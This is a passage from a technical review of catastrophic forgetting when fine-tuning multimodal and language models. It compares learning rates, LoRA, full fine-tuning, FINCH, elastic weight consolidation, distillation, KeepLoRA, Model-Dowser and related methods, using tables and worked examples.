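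It is less certain that the ImageNet knowledge was erased. RegLoRA prevents the loss by restraining the weights, but changes in the weights also cause output shift. A model that has begun to favour common labels could name the wrong breed in the correct form while its internal features still distinguish the breeds. Choosing which entries to protect also explains only part of RegLoRA's benefit. When Chen and colleagues penalised all entries instead of the top 2%, they still obtained about three quarters of the improvement in backward transfer.

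### Right answers from different evidence

Superficial forgetting lowers a model's score even though the ability survives. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* examines the opposite problem, in which a model keeps answering correctly but relies on different evidence. For example, it may learn to guess a likely answer from the wording of a question about a chart, without reading the chart.

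To measure this, the study divides each input into channels, such as the image, the question, text recognised in the image, and the parts of a chart. It then suppresses one channel at a time by masking patches of the image, deleting recognised text or hiding the content words of the question. If $\ell(y\mid x)$ is the loss on the correct answer $y$ for the full input $x$, and $x_{-m}$ is the input without channel $m$, the model's reliance on that channel is

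$$s_m=\max\{0,\;\ell(y\mid x_{-m})-\ell(y\mid x)\},\qquad q_m=\frac{s_m}{\sum_n s_n}.$$

Suppose hiding the recognised text raises the loss by 3, hiding the question's content words raises it by 1, and hiding anything else has no effect. The model relies on the recognised text for 75% of its evidence. If later training reverses the two numbers, the answer may still be correct, but it will depend mainly on the question. The study's main experiments use a refined version of this measure that also includes how much the output probabilities change when a channel is hidden.

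The study tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight tasks, from science questions to documents. Distillation from the previous version of the model reduced the average fall in accuracy from 3.41 points to 1.82. Yet 35.9% of the answers that stayed correct relied mainly on a different channel than before. In a separate breakdown, 27.8% of the preserved answers had switched to relying mainly on the question's wording. Adding a penalty on changes in reliance reduced the share that switched main channel to 14.6%, and training took 1.56 times as much computation as plain sequential LoRA.

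A change of main channel is not always a fault. Recognised text often duplicates what is in the image, so hiding either may have little effect, and a slight change could swap their ranking. The measure also agrees only moderately with a gradient-based estimate of reliance (rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7).

Some of the paper's figures conflict. In its pilot study, hidden forgetting appeared in 66.3% of test groups with distillation and 14.4% with plain sequential tuning. A later table with a similar measure shows the reverse, with 52.9% for distillation and 61.5% for sequential tuning. The appendix also contains passages about an unrelated experiment in federated learning. The effect is plausible, since earlier research found that models can answer visual questions from the wording alone, but its size needs independent confirmation.

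This matters for the attention recipe because the LoRA updates in these experiments changed only attention projections. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on their held-out benchmarks but did not test which evidence the model used. Unchanged accuracy after attention tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model still uses the image as it did before.

### How much is gone for good?

Information that no longer shows in a model's answers can still be recovered from its internal features. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained text-only models on sequences of classification tasks and measured forgetting in three ways. The model's own output layer showed severe forgetting, while a new linear classifier trained on the model's frozen internal features showed almost none. The third test measured how well the features of different classes stayed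 separated, without using a trained classifier, and its result fell between the other two.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues retrained only the output layer. This closed 96% to 99% of the gap to joint training for models trained with replay or distillation, and about three quarters of it for models trained with plain sequential fine-tuning. These figures somewhat overstate the support for the masking hypothesis, because the new output layer learns from labelled examples of the old tasks, and choosing among fixed labels is easier than writing an open-ended answer.

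The apparent trade-off between stability and plasticity also depended on how it was measured. Across models, the correlation between retention of old tasks and gains on new ones averaged −0.74 when measured by the separation of internal features, but only −0.13 when measured by the models' own answers. The answer-based correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Correcting output shift could therefore improve both measured learning and measured retention while the trade-off in the internal features remains.

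Masking explains the sudden collapses after training on counting, the near-zero scores on multiple-choice questions and the rapid recoveries after unrelated training. It probably also explains most of the losses that varied answer styles prevent. Erasure better explains the loss of arbitrary facts when training overwrites the MLP weights that stored them. A new output layer left a quarter of the gap unclosed, and erasure may account for some of that. The lost ability to make fine distinctions between ImageNet classes could be masked or erased, since none of these studies tested whether unrelated training or a new readout restores it. Hidden forgetting fits neither explanation, because the model still gives the correct answer but bases it on different evidence.

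## Is gentler tuning enough?

If forgetting comes largely from needlessly big changes to the weights, the simplest remedy is to make the changes smaller. Lowering the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, does this without old data, extra parameters or a new algorithm. Li and colleagues argue that either a low learning rate or LoRA prevents nearly all forgetting in large multimodal models, and that earlier research overstated the danger. Their evidence comes from single-task experiments and one sequence of five tasks.

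### Two learning rates on one task

Li and colleagues turned ImageNet into multiple-choice questions that ask for the class of a photograph and offer one correct label and three wrong ones. To make the questions hard, they picked the wrong labels at random from the five that CLIP ranked closest to the image. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for one pass over about 1.28 million examples, in 80,000 steps.

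The held-out tests change the images, the questions or both. ImageWikiQA has new questions about ImageNet photographs, while MMMU and VMCBench, another broad collection of visual questions, change both. Nearly all training and test answers are single letters, which removes much of the format effect that inflates forgetting on other benchmarks.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy after tuning and the change from the untuned model on two of the held-out groups. The untuned model scored 80.11 on ImageNet.

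| Part tuned and learning rate | ImageNet | Familiar question, new images | New questions, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, $10^{-5}$ | 91.56 | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Language model, $10^{-6}$ | 91.37 | +1.06 | −1.51 |
| Language model with LoRA, $10^{-4}$ | 91.08 | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder, $10^{-5}$ | 91.08 | −9.90 | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder, $10^{-6}$ | 90.96 | −1.36 | +0.49 |
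| Projector, $10^{-5}$ | 89.68 | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Projector, $10^{-6}$ | 86.86 | +0.26 | +0.05 |

The original table labels the middle column of changes as new questions about familiar images. This label is probably a mistake, because the column's entry for the language model at $10^{-6}$ matches the figures that Li and colleagues give elsewhere for the familiar question on new images.

At the higher learning rate, the language model's score on new questions about new images fell from 61.8 to about 28. Cutting the rate to a tenth prevented almost all of this loss and lowered the ImageNet score by only 0.2 points. This is a much better trade-off than the usual one, in which a model that forgets less also learns less. Only the projector learned noticeably less at the lower rate.

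ImageNet is a favourable case, though, because the model could already answer four questions in five. Li and colleagues also tuned it at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ on two unfamiliar kinds of image. Accuracy rose from 18.2 to 84.3 on microscope pictures of blood cells and from 25.6 to 51.3 on identifying instruments in surgical video, while the score on new questions about new images fell by less than a point each time. They report no run at a higher rate on these images, so it is unclear whether the model could have scored above 51.3 on the surgical instruments. In a test on pathology questions, the MMMU validation score fell by 3.4 points and VMCBench by one, but there is no pathology score to show how much the model gained.

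The low rate also worked on larger models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 9.5 points on ImageNet and lost nothing on new questions about new images. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 25.9 points and lost 3.7. LLaVA may have forgotten more because it had more to learn, or because it is an older and weaker model.

### When the image is familiar and the question is new

The low learning rate did not preserve every ability. On ImageWikiQA, the score of the language model tuned at $10^{-6}$ fell from 53.35 to 42.95. Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to name the object in any ImageNet photograph, whatever the question. To test this, they replaced one wrong option in each ImageWikiQA question with the name of the object shown. For a question about an animal's habitat, the options would include the animal's name.

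This lowered the untuned model's accuracy from 53.25% to 42.05% and the tuned model's from 42.95% to 5.55%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The tuned model scored far below that because it chose the class name almost every time it could, not because of ordinary confusion about the facts.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to its training task and did not lose knowledge. The test strongly supports the claim of overfitting. The claim that no knowledge was lost is less secure, because the model still lost ten points on the original questions, which do not offer the class name as an option. It may have picked whichever option seemed closest to the class name, or it may have lost some of the facts.

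Mixing other material into the training data largely solved the problem. Li and colleagues drew half of the training examples from one of three datasets. Flower images with the same classification question helped only slightly, and questions about text on book covers helped more. LLaVA's broad set of 665,000 instruction examples helped most, though it lowered the ImageNet score by about one point. Raising its share to 70% did not help further. None of the three datasets consists of ImageNet photographs, so the improvement came from training the model to read the question.

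This remedy takes more than gentler settings, because it needs general data and uses half of the training steps on it. Low learning rates and varied data also seem to solve different problems, since low learning rates limit how far the weights move, while varied data keeps training from rewarding the model for ignoring the question.

### Five tasks in sequence

To test whether the recipe works over a sequence of tasks, Li and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the five domains of MLLM-CL without replay. They tried two methods. The first trained a small LoRA update for each task and merged it into the weights before starting the next task with a fresh one. The second trained all the weights at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They compared the results with the scores *MLLM-CL* reports for plain LoRA and for specialised methods, which either choose among task-specific parameters or constrain the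 training. These are the scores at the end of the sequence.

| Method | Remote sensing | Medicine | Driving | Science | Finance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 32.29 | 28.28 | 15.59 | 35.55 | 62.56 | 34.85 |
| Plain LoRA | 26.75 | 25.76 | 0.79 | 18.69 | 70.44 | 28.49 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 41.17 | 30.33 | 18.73 | 37.08 | 92.21 | 43.90 |
| O-LoRA | 62.68 | 35.17 | 16.93 | 34.44 | 92.16 | 48.28 |
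| ModalPrompt | 65.99 | 37.35 | 23.27 | 37.61 | 87.60 | 50.36 |
| L2P | 63.82 | 34.63 | 22.96 | 38.58 | 92.98 | 50.59 |
| One merged LoRA per task | 77.20 | 58.97 | 51.43 | 47.44 | 90.24 | 65.06 |
| All weights at $10^{-6}$ | 79.10 | 61.22 | 52.36 | 50.52 | 91.29 | 66.90 |

The last average is recalculated from the five scores because the published figure of 67.44 does not match them. A fifth specialised method, MoELoRA, ended at 24.97, below even plain LoRA.

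The two simple methods won by about 15 points. They also came close to the results of keeping separate parameters for each task. *MLLM-CL* proposes keeping one LoRA update per task and training a router to choose among them. At rank 8, which Li and colleagues also used, this method's final scores average 65.28. Merging everything into one set of weights gave 65.06, without a router or stored examples.

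Plain LoRA, by contrast, ended below the untuned model, and forgetting was only part of the reason. Just after training on science, it scored 25.62 on science questions, ten points lower than before any tuning. A LoRA update trained on science alone reached 50.17. *MLLM-CL* attributes the shortfall to conflict between tasks, which makes weights from earlier domains a poor starting point for later ones. But both of the simple methods also started science from weights shaped by three earlier domains, and both still scored between 47 and 51 at the end, so this cannot be a general rule. The plain LoRA run seems to have been an unusually weak baseline.

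It is harder to say why sequential tuning did poorly in *MLLM-CL*. The paper lists rank 128 and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ for its own method. Li and colleagues used rank 8 and a rate four times higher, so a lower learning rate cannot explain their LoRA result. They also merged each update before starting the next, warmed up the learning rate for longer and used different training software. The comparison shows that simple sequential tuning can work well on this benchmark, but it does not identify the setting responsible because they did not test these changes separately.

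The comparison also does not show that the specialised methods add nothing, because Li and colleagues took those scores from *MLLM-CL* and did not retune the methods. O-LoRA or L2P might also improve with better settings. The evidence covers five domains in one order, and the models were tested after the sequence only on those domains. A model could still perform well on all five but lose some of its general ability to describe scenes or follow instructions.

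### How carefully do researchers tune their baselines?

Weak baselines like the one in *MLLM-CL* are common. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers that propose variants of LoRA and found that 46 used a single fixed learning rate and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then compared nine variants with plain LoRA on text-only models, searching for the best settings for each method. The best scores fell within 1% to 2% of each other. On one small model, all ten methods scored within 0.84 points of each other, but some needed a learning rate ten times lower than others.

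Curvature explains part of this. The best learning rate tends to be inversely proportional to the largest curvature of the loss, and some variants start training at a point where the loss curves much more sharply. These variants therefore need a lower rate than plain LoRA, which looks slow when trained at their rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that many variants beat plain LoRA at low learning rates, where plain LoRA's updates are too small.

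According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and people often forget to raise it when switching to LoRA. The best rate also depends on the rank, as *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* explains, so two LoRA runs with the same learning rate but different ranks are not equally well tuned.

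These studies measured learning but not forgetting, so they do not show that remedies for forgetting would also perform about equally well. But they give reason to suspect it, as does the 23-point spread in published results for plain sequential LoRA on UCIT. A fair comparison would try several learning rates for every method and plot learning against forgetting at each one. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) partly does this by testing a competing method at five or six learning rates, to check whether a poor choice of rate explained its weaker results.

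### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA's reputation for being gentle dates largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and others. According to the summary in Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT*, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning on demanding material such as code and mathematics but preserved more of the original model. By that account, LoRA offers a different point on the stability-plasticity trade-off but does not eliminate it.

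Thinking Machines' later *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) describes conditions under which LoRA learns about as well as full fine-tuning. One condition concerns which weights it adapts. LoRA on the attention layers alone did worse, even when a higher rank made up the number of trainable weights, which is a reason for caution about tuning only attention. Rank also matters more for some domains than others. In *MLLM-CL*, increasing the rank of the separate updates from 8 to 256 raised the science score from 47.5 to 54.5, but the remote sensing score only from 79.0 to 79.9.

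The case that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning is now weaker, at least when full fine-tuning uses a suitable learning rate. In the ImageNet experiment, LoRA lost 3.0 points on new questions about new images, while full fine-tuning at a rate of $10^{-6}$ lost 1.5. Full fine-tuning also finished slightly ahead in the five-domain sequence. Both differences are small, and Li and colleagues tried only one LoRA learning rate in each experiment.

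LoRA may have a weakness of its own. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. Shrinking these directions after training restored much of the model's fit to its original data and barely affected the new task, which is good evidence that they cause forgetting. They should build up when someone tunes a model on many tasks in turn. Merging five updates did little visible damage in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but merging fifty might do more.

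### Why smaller steps do less damage

A low learning rate might preserve old abilities only because the model has not finished learning the new task. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, ruled this out for four text-only, one-billion-parameter models. They trained each model at several rates and compared the runs at equal training loss. Runs with higher rates still scored worse on six tests of general ability.

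They also measured how far the model's internal features had rotated from the original model's. At the same training loss, higher learning rates produced more rotation, and most of the difference arose early in training. To find out why, they examined individual steps and found that rotation grew roughly in proportion to step size, while the improvement in loss grew more slowly because a long step partly overshoots.

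Suppose, as a made-up example, that a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.9 units and a step of size 2 lowers it by 1.6. Lowering the loss by 14.4 units then takes sixteen small steps or nine large ones. If rotation is proportional to step size and adds up across steps, the small steps rotate the features by 16 units and the large ones by 18. The small steps do less damage but need almost twice as much computation. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found diminishing returns from lowering the learning rate in very small models trained on English and then Spanish. Beyond some point, lowering it further mostly makes training slower.

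How low the learning rate should be depends on the model's original training. In 2025, Jacob Springer and others described "catastrophic overtraining", in which a language model that was originally trained for longer forgets more during later tuning, even though it started out better. Rofin and colleagues trace this to the end of the original training, when developers usually lower the learning rate. Training at rate $\eta$ tends to hold the largest curvature of the loss near $2/\eta$, so lowering the rate allows the curvature to rise, and a tuning step of a given size then does more damage.

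Rofin and colleagues could not compute the curvature of large models directly, so they added random noise to the weights and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. In SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate in the original training was constant. When the rate fell, both sensitivity and forgetting after a fixed amount of tuning jumped. The timing is persuasive, although they say it does not prove a causal link. If the link is causal, a tuning learning rate that is safe for one model may be harmful for another of the same size.

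They advise using the lowest learning rate that does not compromise the new task. But they measured only the loss on the training examples, so their experiments cannot show what that rate is.

### When a low rate learns too little

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, also found that text-only models could reach similar scores on a new domain with a lower learning rate, while losing much less of their general ability. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, tested this approach on harder material. They taught text-only models university chemistry, Galician (a language with few speakers and little training data), and facts about 200 invented authors.

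Their alternative, FINCH, changes the learning rate as training proceeds. If $\ell_i$ is the new task's loss on the batch at step $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, they prove under standard smoothness assumptions that the old loss rises in that step by at most

$$C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{\ell_i}+C_2\,\eta_i^2\,\ell_i,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The proof first limits the damage by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. The gradient comes from the gap between the model's predictions and the correct answers, and its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ell_i}$. Setting $\eta_i=\kappa/\sqrt{\ell_i}$ for some constant $\kappa$ therefore keeps the main term the same at every step. In practice FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate. An average loss of 4 halves the base rate and an average loss of 0.25 doubles it, so training starts gently and speeds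 up as the model learns.

The table shows each new-task score for Qwen3-4B beside the average change on four general benchmarks. The Galician score is the share of comparisons in which another model preferred the tuned model's Galician to the original model's, adjusted for ties.

| Tuning | Invented facts | General change | Chemistry | General change | Galician | General change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
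| None | 53.5 | 0 | 29.2 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Standard | 83.5 | −9.6 | 62.5 | −10.9 | 89.0 | −14.3 |
| Low fixed rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 56.7 | +0.6 | 77.5 | −0.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 51.7 | −2.1 | 90.5 | −13.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 65.0 | −1.6 | 90.0 | −2.4 |

The low fixed rate protected general abilities, but the model learned only about two fifths as much about the invented authors as it did with standard tuning. This trade-off did not appear on ImageNet, probably because the tasks differ. ImageNet supplied over a million examples of something the model could mostly do already, whereas the author profiles supplied a few thousand facts that it could not have known.

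The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simple methods. Prashant and colleagues chose the standard learning rate for its score on the new task, and the low rate because it was the highest that kept general losses under two points. They do not report results for the rates in between, one of which might have offered a better compromise. They also did not test LoRA at a gentle rate, since their lowest was $2\times10^{-4}$, twice the one that worked for Li and colleagues. The low rate also did better on Llama-3-8B, where it reached 94.0 in Galician, against 97.0 for standard tuning.

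FINCH's results are strong for such a small change, but the theory explains them only loosely. The bound describes the worst case and does not account for the direction of each step. It also assumes plain gradient steps, while the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient. When Prashant and colleagues limited the length of the gradient directly, the models either forgot nearly as much as before or learned much less.

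The general average also misses some damage. After the model learned the invented facts with FINCH, its general score was unchanged, but its stated confidence was a less reliable guide to whether it was right. The average can exaggerate losses too. Standard tuning on the same facts cut the length of responses on an instruction-following test from about 1,720 characters to 570, so part of the measured decline may reflect shorter answers.

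A lower learning rate can damage existing abilities more than a higher one. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a text-only model, on worked reasoning for one pass. The model's instruction-following score fell from 64.2 to 54.3 at a rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, and to 40.5 at $10^{-5}$, where it also gained less in mathematics. A second pass at the lower rate improved mathematics but left instruction-following at 41.6. At the lower rate, the model may have picked up the style of the new answers without yet learning to use it well.

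Severe forgetting also remains common in recent experiments. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised tuning lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points across the models it examined. Poorly chosen settings may account for some of that drop, but how far the new task is from the model's original training also matters. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared language models whose original training included a little data from the new domain with models trained without it. The models without that data started tuning with a higher loss on the domain, needed more aggressive tuning to catch up and forgot more general knowledge.

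## Do penalties and weight merging help?

A low learning rate slows changes to every weight equally, including weights that old abilities hardly depend on. Regularisation can instead penalise the changes that do the most damage. Weight merging also aims to limit damage, but it is applied after training. The model learns the new task freely, and merging then moves the tuned weights part of the way back towards the old ones.

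### Penalising changes to important weights

James Kirkpatrick and others introduced the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Suppose a model has finished an old task A with weights $\theta^*_A$. It then trains on a new task B with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2,\qquad F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

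The added term pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring. The Fisher information $F_i$ sets the stiffness of each spring, and $\lambda$ scales them all. The expectation is over inputs $x$ and answers $y$ from task A, with the weights at $\theta^*_A$. If a small change in a weight would hardly alter the probabilities of those answers, $F_i$ is close to zero and the weight can move freely.

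The formula comes from treating the weights after task A as uncertain. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate the weights' probability distribution with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrower where $F_i$ is larger. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this approximation, apart from a constant. $F_i$ approximates the curvature of the old loss along weight $i$.

This takes a lot of memory when a model has billions of weights. The full Fisher matrix would be as large as the Hessian, so the method keeps only the diagonal. For seven billion weights at two bytes each, the diagonal still takes 14 gigabytes, and the old weights take another 14.

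The diagonal is also a rough guide, because it ignores how weights act together. Suppose the old loss depends only on the sum of two weights, with a curvature matrix whose four entries are all 1. Raising both weights by 1 increases the loss by 2, but the diagonal estimate is 1, so the penalty is too weak. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, but the estimate is again 1, so the penalty discourages a harmless change.

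Researchers also have to estimate $F_i$ from a sample. *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021) calls the exact expectation intractable and averages squared gradients over training examples instead. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. A general-purpose model has far more knowledge to preserve, and people who download one usually lack the original data needed to estimate $F_i$.

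### Holding the outputs steady

*Learning without Forgetting* (2016), by Li and Hoiem, constrains the model's outputs and leaves the weights themselves free. Before training on a new task, the method records the old model's output probabilities on the new task's images. For a model with a single output vocabulary, one can write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(\tau)}_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p^{(\tau)}_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

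The second term is a distillation loss, the kind of penalty that Zhu and colleagues tried on LLaVA-OneVision. It raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At $\tau=2$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, so the less likely answers count for more. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) follows the original advice to set $\tau=2$ and weight the two losses equally.

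The method needs no old images, but this limits how well it protects performance on older tasks. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that samples from the current task may represent older tasks poorly. A model that learns from chest X-rays under this loss keeps its old responses to chest X-rays. The loss does not directly constrain its responses to bar charts, which can drift unless the network processes both kinds of image in similar ways.

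*KeepLoRA* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in CLIP, which it trains on eleven image classification tasks in sequence, starting with types of aircraft. Under Learning without Forgetting, CLIP's accuracy on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, fell from 88.4% to 74.5% after the aircraft task alone. Its accuracy on car models, averaged over the nine stages before it trained on cars, was 30.3%, compared with 64.7% for the untuned model.

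The two classical methods, Learning without Forgetting and elastic weight consolidation, have done poorly on large multimodal models. In a comparison on CoIN in *φ-DPO* (Truong, Tran and colleagues, 2026), plain sequential tuning ends at an average of 47.31, Learning without Forgetting at 48.40 and elastic weight consolidation at 48.95. Lai and colleagues found that elastic weight consolidation did not improve on plain sequential tuning.

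These results are weaker evidence against penalties than they seem, because a penalty with a small $\lambda$ is almost the same as no penalty. On the five domains of MLLM-CL, Truong and colleagues report 69.21 for their own version of distillation and 53.00 for plain LoRA. That 16-point gap probably exaggerates the benefit, because the plain LoRA scores are identical to those in another paper's table and so probably come from someone else's training set-up. Still, 69.21 is above the 66.90 that Li and colleagues reached on the same domains with a low learning rate.

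### Keeping new updates out of old directions

Another way to protect old tasks is to restrict the direction of new updates. O-LoRA, a 2023 method for language models, gives each task its own LoRA update $B_tA_t$. The rows of $A_t$ determine which input directions the update responds to. According to Luo and colleagues, O-LoRA adds to the loss the term

$$\sum_{i<t}\big\|A_i A_t^\top\big\|_F^2,$$

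which sums the squared dot products between the new rows and all earlier ones. It is zero when every new row is perpendicular to every old row. If the old rows describe the inputs of old tasks well, the new update then does nothing to those inputs.

KeepLoRA protects directions taken from the model and its data. Let $P$ be a matrix whose columns are the protected input directions, all perpendicular and of length one. Some are the dominant directions of the original weight matrix, and the rest are the dominant directions of the features that each finished task produced. Let $G$ be the gradient at the first step on the new task, with one row per input dimension. KeepLoRA removes the protected part:

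$$\hat G=G-PP^\top G.$$

It builds $A$ from the strongest remaining directions, freezes $A$ and trains only $B$, so the update can change only how the layer responds to unprotected directions.

In two dimensions, suppose old inputs all lie along $p=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the new gradient is $g=(1,\,0)$. Their dot product is 0.6, so the projection gives

$$\hat g=(1,\,0)-0.6\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.64,\,-0.48).$$

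This is perpendicular to $p$, so a step along it leaves the layer's output for old inputs unchanged. Its length is 0.8, so a small step lowers the new loss 80% as fast as an unrestricted step of the same size. If the new gradient had pointed along $p$, none of it would have remained.

Once the second task has used the direction $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, both dimensions are protected and a third task cannot change the layer. A real layer has more dimensions, but the number of perpendicular directions cannot exceed the width of its input. If the input width is 4,096 and each task protects 100 new directions, 41 tasks would exhaust the space. After about 20 tasks, a gradient in a random direction would keep only half of its squared length. KeepLoRA starts with less space because it also protects directions from the original weights.

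The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is the average of the model's scores on the five UCIT tasks after the first, each measured before the model was trained on that task.

| Method | Five domains of MLLM-CL, end | UCIT, end | UCIT tasks not yet trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 34.85 | 31.68 | 34.77 |
| LoRA | 54.52 | 61.35 | 26.84 |
| O-LoRA | 56.07 | 64.06 | 26.95 |
| KeepLoRA | 64.41 | 67.84 | 28.40 |

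KeepLoRA retains trained tasks much better than plain LoRA and learns new ones almost as well. On the final task of each sequence, where forgetting doesn't affect the score, it scored 0.9 points higher than plain LoRA on finance and 0.9 lower on Flickr30k captions. But plain LoRA lost 7.9 points on tasks the model had not yet trained on, and KeepLoRA prevented only about 1.6 points of that loss. Output shift may cause much of the rest. KeepLoRA's final average on the five domains is also slightly below the 65.06 that Li and colleagues reached by merging ordinary LoRA updates one after another.

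On the CLIP sequence, Luo and colleagues added the parts of KeepLoRA one at a time. Plain LoRA had a final score of 59.4. Freezing a random $A$ while training the same number of weights raised this to 69.5, and choosing $A$ from the new gradient raised it to 75.4. Protecting the feature directions of earlier tasks raised it to 86.1. Also protecting the directions of the original weights left the final score unchanged and added only 0.9 points to accuracy on tasks not yet trained. A successor, *KeepLoRA++* (2026), also scales the updates by layer depth.

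### Freezing the most important weights

Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, give each weight an importance score before tuning and then freeze the weights that score highest. For the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ of a layer to output $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij}=\|J_i\|\cdot|W_{ij}|\cdot|h_j|,$$

where $h_j$ is the strength of the input signal and $\|J_i\|$ measures how much the model's final output changes when output $i$ of that layer changes. The product estimates how far the final output would move if the weight changed by as much as its own size. To avoid needing old data, Hwang and colleagues have the model generate 64 prompts from random tokens and average the scores over these. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with one based on real questions.

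Model-Dowser trains only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights in each layer. Tuning the last 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers on ImageNet-R lowered the average score on six older benchmarks from 61.0 to 29.2 with ordinary tuning and to 57.4 with Model-Dowser. On ImageNet-R itself, Model-Dowser scored 88.8, compared with 89.7 for ordinary tuning.

Most of this benefit comes from training few weights rather than from choosing them well. On NVILA-Lite-2B, a smaller model, the average score on the older benchmarks was 13.8 after ordinary tuning of all 28 layers, 54.5 after training a random 10% of the weights, and 56.6 after training the selected 10%. ImageNet-R scores were nearly the same, at 90.7 for the random weights and 90.5 for the selected ones. The learning rate was $2\times10^{-5}$, twice the rate at which Li and colleagues saw severe forgetting in Qwen2.5-VL, so a lower rate might have left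 less forgetting to prevent.

*AWARe* (Liao, Lv and colleagues, 2026) ranks whole output neurons by how strongly they respond to a sample of questions, relative to other neurons in the same layer. It freezes the top 30% in the query, key and value projections and in the projector, then trains the remaining neurons in those layers while the rest of the language model stays frozen. After LLaVA-1.5-7B learned IconQA this way, it kept 98.4% of its scores on four older benchmarks, compared with 73.3% after LoRA tuning. It also scored higher on IconQA than it did with LoRA.

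Selection seems to matter more here than in Model-Dowser. The average score on the older benchmarks was 61.1 before tuning. It fell to 60.1 after tuning with the selected 30% of neurons frozen, and to 49.9 with a random 30% frozen. Freezing only the top 1% gave 58.4. Either a very small group of neurons accounts for much of the old ability, or the random run differed in some other way.

The reduction in learning was much larger on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows scores after tuning on medical or driving questions, along with scores on DocVQA, which tests document reading.

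| Tuning | Medicine | DocVQA afterwards | Driving | DocVQA afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 94.7 | 21.3 | 94.7 |
| Ordinary | 52.1 | 59.9 | 56.0 | 19.0 |
| AWARe | 47.7 | 91.3 | 46.3 | 90.1 |

AWARe preserved almost all of the model's document-reading ability but gave up more than a quarter of the gain on each new task. Over the five domains of MLLM-CL, LLaVA-1.5-7B ended at 62.10 with AWARe. Its medical score fell from 59.4 just after training to 47.0 at the end, mostly during the last task, finance. AWARe also needs some old data when tasks are learned in sequence. Before each new task, Liao and colleagues recomputed the ranking with 100 stored examples from every earlier task.

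### Using preferences to limit change

φ-DPO builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Truong and colleagues take $y^+$ from the new task's reference answers. They have a language model write a plausible but wrong $y^-$ for each, and human annotators check the results. The loss compares the current model with the model from before the new task:

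$$m=\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)},\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-(1-s)^2\log s.$$

Here $m$ measures how much training has widened the gap between the right and wrong answers. The factor $(1-s)^2$ gives more weight to pairs the model does not yet separate well, so that common types of question do not dominate training. Truong and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary supervised loss.

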